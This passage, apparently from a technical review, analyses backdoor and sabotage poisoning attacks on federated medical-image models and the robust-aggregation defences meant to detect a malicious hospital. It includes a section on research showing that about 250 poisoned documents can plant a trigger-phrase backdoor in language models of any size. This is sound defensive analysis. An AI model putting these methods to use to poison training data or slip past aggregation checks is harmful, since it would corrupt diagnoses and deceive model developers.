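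Most of SPA's advantage appears to come from the adjusted trigger. When Zhu and colleagues removed the components that adjust it, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.91% to 68.05%, about the same as ordinary poisoning. An employee who relabels pacemaker patients or adds a simple mark would therefore not get SPA's results. To match them, an attacker would need to compute a pattern from the shared model and get that exact pattern onto patients' scans.

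### An attack with five chances

In *DOPA*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a lone attacker even less time. They started from a model already trained on clean data and allowed the attack only in the first 50 rounds. Ten of 100 participants were again chosen for each round, so the attacker could expect to take part five times. DOPA computes its trigger using several local copies of the model, each trained differently to imitate the variety among honest participants.

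Qin and colleagues averaged each attack's success rate over rounds 51 to 60. With mildly uneven data on CIFAR-10, it was 100% for DOPA, 99.2% for an earlier attack with an optimised trigger (A3FL), and 0.76% for Neurotoxin. With extremely uneven data, the figures were 99.99%, 17.02% and 1.05%. DOPA changed average accuracy on ordinary photos by only 0.1 percentage points with the mildly uneven data.

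Neurotoxin reports a success rate of 0.76%, far below the 63.79% that Zhu and colleagues measured, although both teams used one attacker, CIFAR-10 and the same type of network. The experiments differed in how many chances the attacker had, among other settings. A low success rate for an attacker with five appearances is therefore weak evidence that a consortium is safe when H sends 50 updates in 50 rounds.

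Qin and colleagues also tried one of DOPA's triggers on a model that had never received a poisoned update, and the trigger still fooled the model 50.38% of the time. An attack that works on an unpoisoned model is evasion rather than a backdoor. Poisoning therefore doesn't account for all of DOPA's 100% success rate, although the increase suggests that it made the trigger much more effective.

Qin and colleagues tested DOPA against 12 defences on CIFAR-10 with mildly uneven data. Its success rate fell below 90% against only two of them, to 42.75% and 46.02%. Both figures are lower than the rate on the unpoisoned model, so those two defences may have blocked the backdoor almost completely.

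The effect did not carry over to TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, where the trigger rarely worked when a strict defence excluded the attacker's updates. Under basic averaging, DOPA reached a 77.98% success rate on the same dataset, which is better evidence that one participant planted a backdoor.

With several of the defences in place, DOPA's success rate stayed near 100% for 2,000 rounds, even though the attack stopped at round 50. Qin and colleagues ran all the attacks with a single random seed, so they did not measure how much the results vary between runs. The trigger was large, 5 by 5 pixels in a 32 by 32 image. A patch covering the same fraction of a 2,000 by 3,000 pixel X-ray would measure about 310 by 470 pixels, and a radiologist would probably see it.

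### The number of poisoned images or their share

H's 250 poisoned images make up 0.25% of the federation's data. This small share is less reassuring if a backdoor needs a certain number of examples rather than a certain percentage of the training set.

The best evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016%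 of the training data.

The same pattern appeared when existing models were adapted to new tasks. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

In ordinary training, each batch with a poisoned example pushes the model towards the backdoor. Adding clean data adds batches without making that push smaller. The extra batches protect the model only if they make it forget the backdoor. Souly and colleagues observed this forgetting when all the poisoned examples came at the start of training. Enough clean training afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

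Averaging changes this because it multiplies every adjustment from H by H's weight. If the adjustments are small and their effects add up, 250 poisoned images at a hospital with a weight of 5% have the same effect in one round as 12.5 images at full weight. The next table applies this approximation to four versions of the example federation, ignoring forgetting.

| Federation | Poisoned images | Share of all images | H's weight | Full-strength equivalent per round |
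|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 20 hospitals | 250 | 0.25% | 5% | 12.5 |
| The other 19 double their images | 250 | 0.13% | 2.6% | 6.4 |
| 80 more honest hospitals join | 250 | 0.05% | 1% | 2.5 |
| H adds 5,000 unaltered X-rays | 250 | 0.24% | 9.5% | 23.8 |

The number of poisoned images is the same in every row, but their effect varies almost tenfold. The poisoned share doesn't predict the effect well either. When H adds correctly labelled X-rays, that share falls slightly, yet the effect nearly doubles because H's whole update gains weight. A consortium could remove this advantage by giving every hospital the same fixed weight.

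Repetition helps the attacker because H trains on the same 250 images in every round. After 50 rounds, their combined effect equals that of 625 full-strength uses in the original federation, or 125 if 80 more hospitals join. Adding honest hospitals therefore slows the attack even if their training doesn't erase any of the backdoor, but more rounds can make up for this.

A result from Souly and colleagues supports the idea that the size of each adjustment to the model matters. When they cut the learning rate, which sets that size, to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90. That is only a 4.5-fold increase, so an attacker whose update has a weight of 5% in the average might not need 20 times as many poisoned images. The comparison is loose because averaging also scales down the honest hospitals' updates.

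Model replacement shows more clearly that the number of poisoned images needed to plant a backdoor is not fixed. In experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attacker with as few as nine different trigger photos could plant a backdoor in one round by scaling up its model update, while data poisoning without scaling failed.

Abtahi and colleagues' figure of 100 to 500 poisoned images is therefore incomplete for a federation unless it is given with the hospital's weight and the number of rounds. Souly and colleagues' language-model results cannot confirm the figure, because their experiments included neither medical images nor federated training. A direct test would keep H's poisoned X-rays fixed, add honest hospitals, and measure how the attack success rate changes.

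## What experiments on medical images have measured

Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026), in *Secure yet fragile*, attacked medical image classifiers trained by five simulated hospitals and reported backdoor success rates of up to 100%. But several of these models did so badly on clean images that the attack seems to have broken them instead of planting a hidden backdoor.

Fime and colleagues used three sets of images from MedMNIST, a public collection whose standard images measure only 28 by 28 pixels: PathMNIST (nine classes of tissue from colorectal slides), OrganAMNIST (eleven classes of organ in CT slices) and TissueMNIST (eight classes of kidney cell). They resized the images to 224 by 224 pixels for CLIP, a network pre-trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. CLIP's image encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, stayed frozen. The hospitals trained only the head,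 the final part of the network, which turns those features into a diagnosis.

Fime and colleagues ran training for 50 rounds, and most of each hospital's images came from a single class. In their threat model, the attacker controls one hospital. They do not state what the trigger looked like, how many images carried it, or which class the attacker chose.

### When the attack breaks the model

With plain federated averaging, the attack succeeded on 99.93% of triggered PathMNIST images, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 84.74% to 18.69%. On TissueMNIST, it succeeded on 100% of triggered images and lowered clean accuracy from 58.96% to 32.07%. A consortium that tested either model before release would reject it for its low accuracy.

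A model that gave every TissueMNIST image the same label could produce these figures. If that label were the attacker's target, the attack success rate would be 100%, and clean accuracy would equal that class's share of the test images. Plain averaging also scores exactly 32.07% on TissueMNIST elsewhere in the paper, under four different evasion attacks at three strengths each, when one particular defence is in use. Twelve separate tests are unlikely to agree to two decimal places unless the model was giving every image the same label.

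FedProx, a variant of averaging that penalises a hospital's local training for moving far from the shared model, gave better evidence of a real backdoor. On TissueMNIST, the attack succeeded at least 99.84% of the time, while clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 45.99% to between 43.48% and 44.96%. A model that gave every image the same answer would score 32.07%, so these models were presumably telling some clean images apart, and the trigger overrode their ability to do so. FedBN, in which each hospital keeps its own normalisation layers to suit its data, gave similar results on the same images. However, a classifier that is right less than half the time is a poor substitute for a clinical one. On PathMNIST, where FedProx was about 76% accurate with or without the attack, the attack succeeded only 51% to 56% of the time.

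### Why FedPer scored both 0% and 100%

In FedPer, hospitals share the lower part of the network but each keeps its own head. The attack success rate under FedPer was 0% on OrganAMNIST, 9% to 11% on PathMNIST and 100% on TissueMNIST. Most of this variation follows from how Fime and colleagues set up the experiment, though they describe it as mixed behaviour.

The hospitals shared only a frozen encoder, which none of them could change, and kept the heads they trained to themselves, so the attacker had no way to pass a backdoor to the other four hospitals. Random guessing among the nine PathMNIST classes would also produce a rate of about 11%. The 0% on OrganAMNIST may be partly due to a weak classifier as well. FedPer was only 40.84% accurate on those images without an attack, and a classifier that poor may never output some of the eleven classes.

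If the training worked as described, the 100% attack success rate on TissueMNIST cannot have come from a backdoor that spread from one hospital to the others. Clean accuracy was again 32.07%, which suggests another model that gives the same answer for every image. Fime and colleagues do not specify which hospital's head they tested. If it was the attacker's, the poisoned data could have ruined it without affecting the other hospitals. If they averaged the results of all five heads, the attacker's head could have contributed at most 20 percentage points, and the other four must have failed for some other reason.

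These results don't show whether a local head protects a hospital. In the usual form of FedPer, hospitals do train the layers they share, so a backdoor could spread through those layers.

### A trigger that covers the evidence

A frozen encoder makes a backdoor harder to plant because the network cannot learn a new feature that responds to the trigger. Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues studied this in *Let's focus* (2026), using federated transfer learning, where the coordinator trains the encoder on public data and the members then train only the head. Their federation had ten members, one of them malicious, and used ResNet-18, a common image network. On four sets of photographs, ordinary patch and watermark triggers succeeded less than 5% of the time.

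The FB-FTL attack replaces the part of each image that matters most to the network's decision with a pattern computed to resemble the attacker's chosen class. In the paper that introduced it, the attack succeeded on 68.5% to 91.1% of triggered photographs. On medical images, it succeeded on 83.7% for PathMNIST, 77.1% for TissueMNIST and 96.7% for OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans in four classes. None of the six defences tested in the paper stopped it on every dataset.

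Clean accuracy under attack was 84.6%, 67.2% and 72.4% respectively. The medical results include no accuracy for an unattacked model, so they do not show how much the attack lowered accuracy. PathMNIST accuracy was about three points higher with less visible versions of the trigger, which suggests that the original version lowered it somewhat.

It is also unclear how much data the attacker poisoned. Arazzi and colleagues define the poisoning rate as a fraction of the malicious member's own images and set it at 1%, but they also say that the poisoned images make up around 1% of the entire training set. Each member held about 4,500 PathMNIST images, so the attacker altered either about 45 of them or several hundred.

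The poisoning may have contributed little to the attack's success. Because the pattern imitates the attacker's chosen class, it might also make a model trained without poisoning misclassify images, as DOPA's trigger did about half the time. Arazzi and colleagues report the accuracy of unattacked models on photographs, but they don't report how often the trigger makes those models misclassify, and that rate is needed to distinguish a backdoor from evasion.

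Several of their other results look more like evasion:

- On three of the four photograph sets, the success rates in a test with 1% poisoning and another with 30% differed by less than five percentage points.
- Increasing the federation from 10 members to 100, still with one attacker, lowered the success rate by at most 5%.
- When the attacker took part in only the first 10 of 20 training epochs, the success rate fell by an average of 5%.

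Arazzi and colleagues attribute this stability to the frozen encoder, whose features the trigger exploits. They are probably right, but if the trigger works mainly through an encoder the attacker never modified, the attacker has little need to poison the training.

An attacker using FB-FTL on patients would have to compute a new pattern for each scan and paste it over the region that shows the disease. This is closer to erasing a tumour from a CT scan than to adding a small mark in the corner. It could hide the disease from a radiologist or make the tampering obvious. LPIPS measures the visible difference between images, with 0 meaning no difference. The pattern scored between 0.06 and 0.29 on photographs, while the other triggers all scored below 0.02. A version blended into the original image scored below 0.1 and succeeded on 93.3% of retinal scans, but on only 65.0% of PathMNIST images.

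### A faint trigger in skin photographs

The strongest reported combination of a working model and a faint trigger comes from Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning Backdoor Attack Based on Frequency Domain Injection*. They trained ResNet-18 on ISIC-2019, which contains 25,331 skin-disease images in eight diagnostic categories. They split the images among 100 simulated participants and chose ten for each round. The trigger altered the images' low frequencies, as FIBA's does. The attacker's target class was melanocytic nevus, an ordinary mole, so the backdoored model would classify a melanoma image with the trigger as harmless.

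The attack succeeded on about 98% to 99.7% of triggered images, with accuracy on clean images between 74% and 79%. But it used a lot of poisoned data, since Liu and colleagues describe the attacker as adding a triggered copy of every image in its training set.

The study's attacker also multiplied its update by ten before sending it, which is enough to replace the shared model completely when a round has ten equally weighted participants. The study therefore does not show that poisoned skin images alone would have been enough to plant the backdoor.

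The table lists experiments with a reported trigger, attack success rate and clean accuracy. Where it gives two accuracies, the first was measured without an attack and the second with one. A single accuracy or range was measured with the attack. Fime and colleagues tested three attack strengths, and the table shows results for the middle one.

| Study and method | Images | Members (compromised) | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
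|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fime and colleagues, plain averaging | PathMNIST | 5 (1) | 84.74% → 18.69% | 99.93% |
| Fime and colleagues, plain averaging | TissueMNIST | 5 (1) | 58.96% → 32.07% | 100% |
| Fime and colleagues, plain averaging | OrganAMNIST | 5 (1) | 90.12% → 33.24% | 70.78% |
| Fime and colleagues, FedProx | PathMNIST | 5 (1) | 75.45% → 76.27% | 55.99% |
| Fime and colleagues, FedProx | TissueMNIST | 5 (1) | 45.99% → 43.48% | 99.89% |
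| Fime and colleagues, FedProx | OrganAMNIST | 5 (1) | 76.08% → 65.34% | 41.00% |
| Arazzi and colleagues, FB-FTL | PathMNIST | 10 (1) | 84.6% | 83.7% |
| Arazzi and colleagues, FB-FTL | OCTMNIST | 10 (1) | 72.4% | 96.7% |
| Arazzi and colleagues, FB-FTL | TissueMNIST | 10 (1) | 67.2% | 77.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, frequency trigger | ISIC-2019 | 100 (one or more) | 74–79% | 98–99.7% |

Success rates alone are not enough to rank the attacks, because the experiments differed in what the attacker could do and in how often the classifier was wrong without an attack. One attacker could paste a pattern over the diagnostic part of the image, and another could enlarge its update tenfold. A model that misclassifies more than a quarter of clean retinal scans will put some of them in the attacker's chosen class by accident, and those errors count as successful attacks if the scans carry the trigger.

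### Poisoning without a backdoor

Some experiments on medical images poisoned the training data, but only to make the model perform worse. *Minimal data poisoning attack in federated learning for medical image classification* (2025) introduces an attack called FL-AGMA and tests it on chest X-rays (Covid-chestxray), slides of lymph-node tissue (Camelyon17) and photographs of skin lesions (HAM10000). The attack alters the regions of each image that most influence the classifier, and adjusts its strength to stay inconspicuous.

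The main result is that test accuracy fell by 44.49% at an "image distortion degree" of 24%. The study uses this degree to measure how much the attacker can manipulate the images, not the share of images or hospitals that were malicious. A loss of accuracy this large is general sabotage, which ordinary tests would reveal even if the changes to the images looked subtle.

Jin and Li (2022), in *Backdoor Attack is A Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis*, attacked a federation of four simulated hospitals that trained a generative adversarial network to make synthetic skin images. This kind of system trains a generator, which makes images, against a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones. Each hospital had 1,000 images of 256 by 256 pixels. The hospitals shared their generators and kept their discriminators private.

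In one experiment, a malicious hospital put the same 16-by-16-pixel patch of random colours on every image it held. Its discriminator could then recognise real images by the patch alone, so its generator got no useful feedback on how to improve its synthetic images. Averaging the hospitals' models spread the damage to the shared generator. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far synthetic images are from real ones, rose from 121.76 to 393.86.

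Jin and Li called this a backdoor because they borrowed the patch from backdoor attacks on classifiers. But a generator starts from random noise, so there is no input scan to carry a trigger, and the attack degraded its output in general. The follow-up, *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022), extended the attack to generators of labelled images and tried several types of trigger on greyscale and colour datasets. It also found that the corrupted images were of little use for training diagnostic models, which is a real harm but a noticeable one.

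Two more recent papers continue to study sabotage, with attacks that have no trigger. In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, one member adds noise to its own scans. In *Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI using multisignal gradient fingerprinting*, the malicious members combine false labels with noise and enlarged updates.

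### Evasion in a federated setting

Most of the results in Fime and colleagues' paper concern evasion, not poisoning. They altered the test images given to finished models. The strongest setting of one attack, PGD, cut the accuracy of a model trained with plain averaging on OrganAMNIST from 90.12% to 49.07%. They describe such alterations as spreading through federated aggregation, but in these tests the attacker acts after training, when no updates are left to combine.

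*Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging* (Darzi, Dubost and colleagues, 2023) measures the danger of giving every member of a federation a copy of the shared model. Three simulated hospitals trained classifiers on brain MRI scans and images of lymph-node tissue. The malicious hospital trained on its data as the others did and sent nothing corrupt to the coordinator. It then used its copy of the model to work out small image changes that would mislead the model. The study is easy to mistake for one of poisoning because the attacker is a member of the federation, but it provides no evidence that one member can plant a backdoor in the shared model.

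### From simulated federations to hospitals

Hospital H has a weight of 5% in its federation. A single attacker has about 20% in the five-member federation and 10% in the ten-member one. In the toy model of dilution, where honest training erases 5% of the backdoor each round, those weights would sustain backdoor strengths of 0.83 and 0.69, compared with 0.51 for H. Success in a small simulated federation therefore probably overstates what an attacker with the same poisoned data could do among 20 hospitals.

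The simulated hospitals also differ from one another less than real ones do. All the studies in the table split public datasets among simulated hospitals. Arazzi and colleagues distributed their medical images at random, so each hospital had nearly the same mix. Fime and colleagues gave each hospital a different dominant class, which imitates differences in patients' diagnoses but not in scanners or labelling habits.

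Attacks could be easier when participants' data differ more. When Arazzi and colleagues divided the classes of CIFAR-10 photographs more unevenly among participants, FB-FTL's success rate rose from 81.1% to 88.5%, but also varied more between runs. *Towards Robust Federated Learning*, which tested poisoning on medical imaging tasks, also found that poisoning did more harm when the data were heterogeneous. Camelyon17 would allow a more realistic test of backdoors because its slides come from five Dutch medical centres.

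The test images also differ from clinical X-rays. A standard MedMNIST image has 784 pixels, while an X-ray of 2,000 by 3,000 pixels has six million. Even the smallest patch that Jin and Li used, 0.39% of the image, would measure about 125 by 188 pixels on that X-ray. The faint frequency trigger avoids this problem, but Liu and colleagues tested it on skin photographs rather than on images that radiologists examine at different contrast settings.

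Few of the experiments were repeated enough times to show how much the results vary by chance. Fime and colleagues averaged their tests of evasion defences over three runs but give single figures for the backdoor. Plain averaging produced identical figures at all three attack strengths, even on OrganAMNIST, where the model was not simply giving every image the same label, which suggests that the three results came from one trained model. With FedPer, accuracy on clean PathMNIST images rose from 75.75% to about 83% under attack, and poisoning does not explain an improvement of that size.

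Arazzi and colleagues averaged several runs, and the standard deviation of their attack success rates on medical data reached 6.19 percentage points. The brain MRI study of sabotage is a better statistical example because its main tests used five random seeds and reported 95% confidence intervals. One of its datasets contained 436 clinical MRI sessions from 376 people. But 40% of the members in the main tests were malicious, equivalent to eight of 20 hospitals.

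The experiments also provide little support for claims in some threat analyses that a very small share of poisoned data can plant a backdoor. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which one of 50 institutions contributes 250 poisoned samples among 20,000 legitimate ones. They calculate this as 0.025% of the federation's data and consider it enough. In the nearest test, by Arazzi and colleagues, ordinary triggers almost always failed when the attacker poisoned 1% of its own images. That was 0.1% of the federation's images, four times the share in the hypothetical case. The frozen encoder probably explains much of that failure, so the result does not rule out a backdoor from 250 samples in a federation that trains the whole network, a case that none of the experiments in the table tested.

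## Detecting a malicious hospital from its updates

In robust aggregation, the coordinator compares the hospitals' updates before combining them, and shrinks, down-weights or discards any that look unusual. This requires access to each hospital's update, which secure aggregation hides.

Hospital H is hard to spot this way because 95% of its X-rays are unaltered, so most of its update is what an honest hospital would send. Honest updates also differ from one another, so the coordinator has to distinguish the effects of poisoned images from those of unusual patients.

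### Seven hospitals and one parameter

Suppose seven hospitals have the same number of images and each sends a change to one parameter. Five general hospitals send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. A children's hospital sends 3.0, because children's chests look different from adults', and the compromised hospital sends 1.4.

The median is 1.1. If the coordinator discards the update furthest from the median, it drops the children's hospital, at a distance of 1.9, and keeps the attacker, at 0.3. The attacker's weight then rises from a seventh to a sixth. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because any limit that excludes a distance of 0.3 also excludes 1.9.

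The filter also changes the result more than the attacker does. The six honest hospitals average 1.367, and adding the attacker raises the average to 1.371. The filter then drops the children's hospital, which lowers it to 1.10. The attacker could still plant a backdoor despite its small effect on this parameter, because a backdoor can consist of small changes to many parameters.

### Size limits, medians and trimmed means

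The simplest rule limits the length of each update. If ‖Δ_k‖ is the length of hospital k's update and C is the limit, the coordinator replaces Δ_k with

Δ_k · min(1, C/‖Δ_k‖)

An update within the limit is left unchanged, and one 20 times longer than the limit is scaled down to a twentieth of its length. This counters model replacement but has little effect on data poisoning. The rule works best when honest updates have similar lengths. With the limit C set to the median length of 1.1, the children's hospital's update is scaled to 37% of its original length and the attacker's to 79%.

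The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. For parameter j, with n now standing for the number of hospitals, it gives

w_j(t+1) = w_j(t) + median(Δ_1,j, …, Δ_n,j)

In the example, the parameter changes by 1.1. The trimmed mean instead discards the b highest and b lowest values for each parameter and averages the remaining n − 2b. With b = 1, it discards 0.9 and 3.0 and gives 1.14, an average that includes the attacker's 1.4. Both rules work only if most hospitals are honest and their values cluster, and the trimmed mean also requires b to be at least the number of attackers.

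Taking the median of the hospitals' updates suppresses anything the model could learn from only one hospital. For example, the thymus, a gland in the chest, is often prominent on infants' X-rays, and a detector has to learn not to mistake it for disease. If only the children's hospital has such images, the other hospitals' changes to a parameter that responds to the thymus will be near zero, and so will the median. The same would be true of a parameter that responds only to H's mark, so the median can suppress legitimate learning about rare patients as well as a backdoor.

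### Krum

Krum compares whole updates and adopts just one of them. If the coordinator expects up to f attackers, it scores each update by its distances to the nearest n − f − 2 others:

score(k) = Σ ‖Δ_k − Δ_j‖²

Krum scores each hospital's update by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of hospitals and f is the number of attackers to allow for. It then applies the update with the lowest score to the shared model. Krum requires n ≥ 2f + 3, so each score covers at least f + 1 neighbours. Even if f attackers send identical updates, each attacker's score must therefore include distances to honest updates. Krum can allow for up to eight attackers among twenty hospitals, one among five, and none among four.

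With seven hospitals and f = 1, each score covers four neighbours. The two hospitals that sent 1.0 tie for the lowest score at 0.06. The attacker scores 0.45 and the children's hospital 13.41. Krum therefore excludes the attacker, but it also discards the updates from five honest hospitals in that round. A variant called Multi-Krum keeps several low-scoring updates. If it keeps n − f, which is six here, it drops only the children's hospital's update and keeps the attacker's. Both versions rely on honest updates forming one close group.

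### FLAME and FLTrust

FLAME compares the directions of updates before it limits their size. It measures the angle between two updates by their cosine:

cos(Δ_i, Δ_j) = (Δ_i · Δ_j)/(‖Δ_i‖·‖Δ_j‖)

The cosine of the angle between two updates is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. FLAME clusters the updates by angle and discards those outside the main cluster. It then shortens any remaining update that is longer than the median, averages the updates, and adds random noise meant to disrupt any backdoor that got through.

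All seven changes to the single parameter were positive, so an example with updates in different directions needs at least two parameters. Suppose a general hospital sends (1, 0), the attacker (1, 0.3) and the children's hospital (1, 1). The cosine similarity with the general hospital's update is 0.96 for the attacker and 0.71 for the children's hospital. FLAME needs a majority of honest hospitals whose updates point in similar directions, and the children's hospital is more likely than the attacker to fall outside that majority.

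FLTrust compares each update with one that the coordinator computes itself. The coordinator trains the current model on a small trusted dataset to obtain a reference update, Δ_0, and gives each hospital a score of

s_k = max(0, cos(Δ_k, Δ_0))

It then rescales every update to the reference's length and averages them with these scores as weights:

w(t+1) = w(t) + Σ s_k·(‖Δ_0‖/‖Δ_k‖)·Δ_k / Σ s_k

An update pointing away from the reference gets a weight of zero. This removes the need for an honest majority, but honest updates still have to resemble the reference. If the trusted X-rays come from general hospitals and give a reference of (1, 0), the attacker's update scores 0.96 and the children's hospital's scores 0.71. Adding children's X-rays to the trusted set would narrow the gap.

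In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object that keeping clean data on the server contradicts the privacy guarantees of federated learning. This is less of a problem for a hospital consortium, which could use public X-rays or images that one member has permission to share.

### The cost to under-represented patients

Many of the early rules were developed in settings where members had similar data. A comparison table in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (2022) lists most of the defences from 2017 to 2019 as suited only to similarly distributed data. Hospitals' data vary between sites, and hospitals with the most unusual patients differ most from the rest.

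If a rule keeps excluding the children's hospital, the shared model gets little training on children's X-rays. It still makes errors on them, so the children's hospital continues to send large updates while the general hospitals' updates shrink. This difference in size could grow from round to round and make further exclusion more likely.

The consortium might not notice the harm from excluding a children's hospital. Suppose children make up 5% of the collapsed lungs in its test set, and the exclusion lowers sensitivity for children from 90% to 70%. Overall sensitivity falls only from 90% to 89%, which is within chance variation for 1,000 cases. Measuring sensitivity separately for each hospital and age group can reveal the drop, and is much easier than testing for an unknown trigger.

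### Statistics on a handful of members

A common rule of thumb flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. With ten or fewer hospitals, no value can be that far from the mean, because an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation. The greatest possible distance is (n − 1)/√n standard deviations, which is 2.27 for seven hospitals, 2.85 for ten and 4.25 for 20. The children's hospital is at 2.21, close to the maximum for seven.

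A lower threshold causes more false alarms. If each honest hospital has a 5% chance of exceeding it in a given round, there is a 62% chance that at least one of 19 will exceed it, assuming their updates vary independently. Over 50 rounds, the coordinator would flag each honest hospital two or three times on average.

Averaging independent measurements from 50 rounds cuts this noise by a factor of about seven, so a small but persistent oddity in H's updates might become visible. But the children's hospital's updates also differ persistently, and that difference would stand out even more clearly. The coordinator would still have to find out why each hospital is unusual.

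### Medical tests against sabotage

The best-known defences designed for medical images have mainly faced attackers who try to ruin the model, not to plant a backdoor. Alkhunaizi, Kamzolov and colleagues (2022), in *Suppressing Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Medical Imaging*, introduced distance-based outlier suppression, or DOS. The coordinator measures the distance and the angle between every pair of hospitals' parameters. A statistical method called COPOD turns these measurements into an outlier score r_k for each hospital, and the hospital's weight is

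exp(−r_k) / Σ exp(−r_j)

Each extra point on the outlier score multiplies a hospital's weight relative to the others by about 0.37. No hospital is excluded outright, but one that scores three points above the rest gets only 5% of the weight that each of them gets.

Alkhunaizi and colleagues simulated ten hospitals sharing 191,456 chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Without an attack, DOS and plain averaging both scored 0.70. When four hospitals sent random noise, plain averaging and the trimmed mean dropped to 0.50, while DOS and the median scored 0.69. When the four sent a mix of noise and enlarged parameters, the median dropped to 0.54, but DOS and Krum scored 0.67.

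When skin images were split unevenly among ten hospitals, DOS worked with up to five malicious hospitals but failed with six. It was scored on a common test set, so the results do not show how it affected individual hospitals. Alkhunaizi and colleagues leave fairness between hospitals to future work.

In the test closest to H's attack, one hospital trained on false labels for a single class. Plain averaging and DOS both scored 0.69, almost the same as without an attack. Alkhunaizi and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy on the targeted class would still suffer, but they concentrated on general sabotage because they considered it more damaging.

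A year later, *DISBELIEVE* (Joshi, Upadhya and colleagues, 2023) showed that DOS also failed against sabotage when the malicious updates stayed close to honest ones. Four of ten hospitals attacked together in the X-ray and skin experiments, and three of ten in the breast-tissue experiment. The table gives AUC without and with the attack.

| Images | DOS | Krum | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.71 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.43 | 0.71 → 0.52 |
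| Skin lesions | 0.72 → 0.52 | 0.70 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.70 |
| Breast tissue | 0.81 → 0.50 | 0.83 → 0.50 | 0.78 → 0.75 |

DOS and Krum dropped to roughly the level of guessing on all three datasets. This undermines the idea that a harmful update must be far from the others, but the result required the equivalent of six to eight malicious hospitals in a federation of 20. Joshi and colleagues define the attack for two or more compromised members, so the result is not direct evidence about H acting alone.

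*Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI using multisignal gradient fingerprinting*, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, describes OptiGradTrust, a defence that combines six measures of each update. The first four are the update's length, its direction relative to a trusted reference, its similarity to other hospitals' updates, and whether its parameter changes have the usual signs. The fifth is how atypical the update is, as measured by a neural network trained on normal updates. The sixth is the Shapley value, an estimate of how much the update improves the model when combined with different groups of other updates.

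When four of ten simulated hospitals were malicious, how well the defence detected them depended heavily on the type of sabotage. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged hospitals that were malicious with the share of malicious hospitals that were flagged. A perfect score is 1. On clinical MRI scans, the defence scored 0.98 for enlarged updates and 0.80 for random noise, but only 0.38 each for false labels and reversed updates. In tests on a second MRI dataset where only one hospital in ten reversed its updates, the defence never detected it.

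Even the F1 score of 0.98 is uncertain. In another experiment in the paper, with the same scans, attack and number of runs, the defence scored 0.63 because it caught only 47% of the malicious hospitals instead of all of them.

When attackers enlarged their updates, accuracy on the clinical scans was 68.05% with OptiGradTrust and 68.27% with plain averaging. The test set had only about 87 scans, too few to show which method was better. In a single run on the second dataset, OptiGradTrust did much better, with 89.13% accuracy against 78.81% for plain averaging.

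The paper treats stable accuracy as a safeguard when detection fails. This is reasonable for sabotage, which lowers accuracy, but a backdoored model is still accurate on clean scans. Shapley values can also miss a malicious hospital. In one run, the highest value went to a malicious hospital whose data resembled the test set. H could also score well because of its 4,750 unaltered X-rays.

The paper does not claim that the defence is ready for clinical use. It calls for validation on at least one large multi-centre MRI collection, and for separate results by site, age, scanner maker and magnetic field strength. It also calls for a prospective evaluation under a documented quality management system, followed by regulatory review.

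### Tests against backdoors

The broadest comparison of backdoor defences cited here, Dao and colleagues' BackFed benchmark, uses no medical images. Its main image experiments divide the CIFAR-10 photographs among 100 participants, ten of whom take part in each round. The attacker controls ten of the 100, so a round includes one malicious participant on average, with a weight of 10%, twice H's. Malicious participants poison 31% of each training batch, compared with H's 5%, but don't know which aggregation rule the coordinator uses.

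The attack begins once the model has converged and lasts 300 rounds. The table gives average attack success rates over the last 30 rounds for a fixed patch and for two attacks with computed triggers, A3FL and IBA. The last column shows a separate attack in which the malicious participants send enlarged updates in a single round.

| Rule | Fixed patch | A3FL | IBA | Enlarged updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
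| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 96.9% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Size limit | 48.9% | 90.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Median | 59.5% | 98.9% | 100% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 31.9% | 100% | 75.8% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 64.5% | 60.8% | 0.0% |

The size limit stopped the enlarged updates but barely affected the patch attack, which doesn't depend on size. The trimmed mean did worse against the patch than plain averaging, possibly because it discarded more honest values than poisoned ones. Krum did best against the patch. It failed against the enlarged updates because they resembled one another and so looked like a close group, which a lone hospital couldn't form without accomplices.

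The robust learning rate reverses the change to any parameter when too few updates would move it in the same direction. Under this rule, the patch's success rate varied widely between rounds and reached 100% in at least one. The average success rate doesn't show this variation, which matters because a consortium releases the model from a single round. In training without an attack, the rule also reduced accuracy from 74.8% to 27.9%, while the median reduced it to 54.1%, Krum to 68.2% and the size limit to 73.3%.

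IBA's 100% success rate is only partly due to poisoning. Dao and colleagues found that computed triggers could fool the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before the attackers sent any poisoned updates. No aggregation rule can prevent this part of the effect, because it is evasion.

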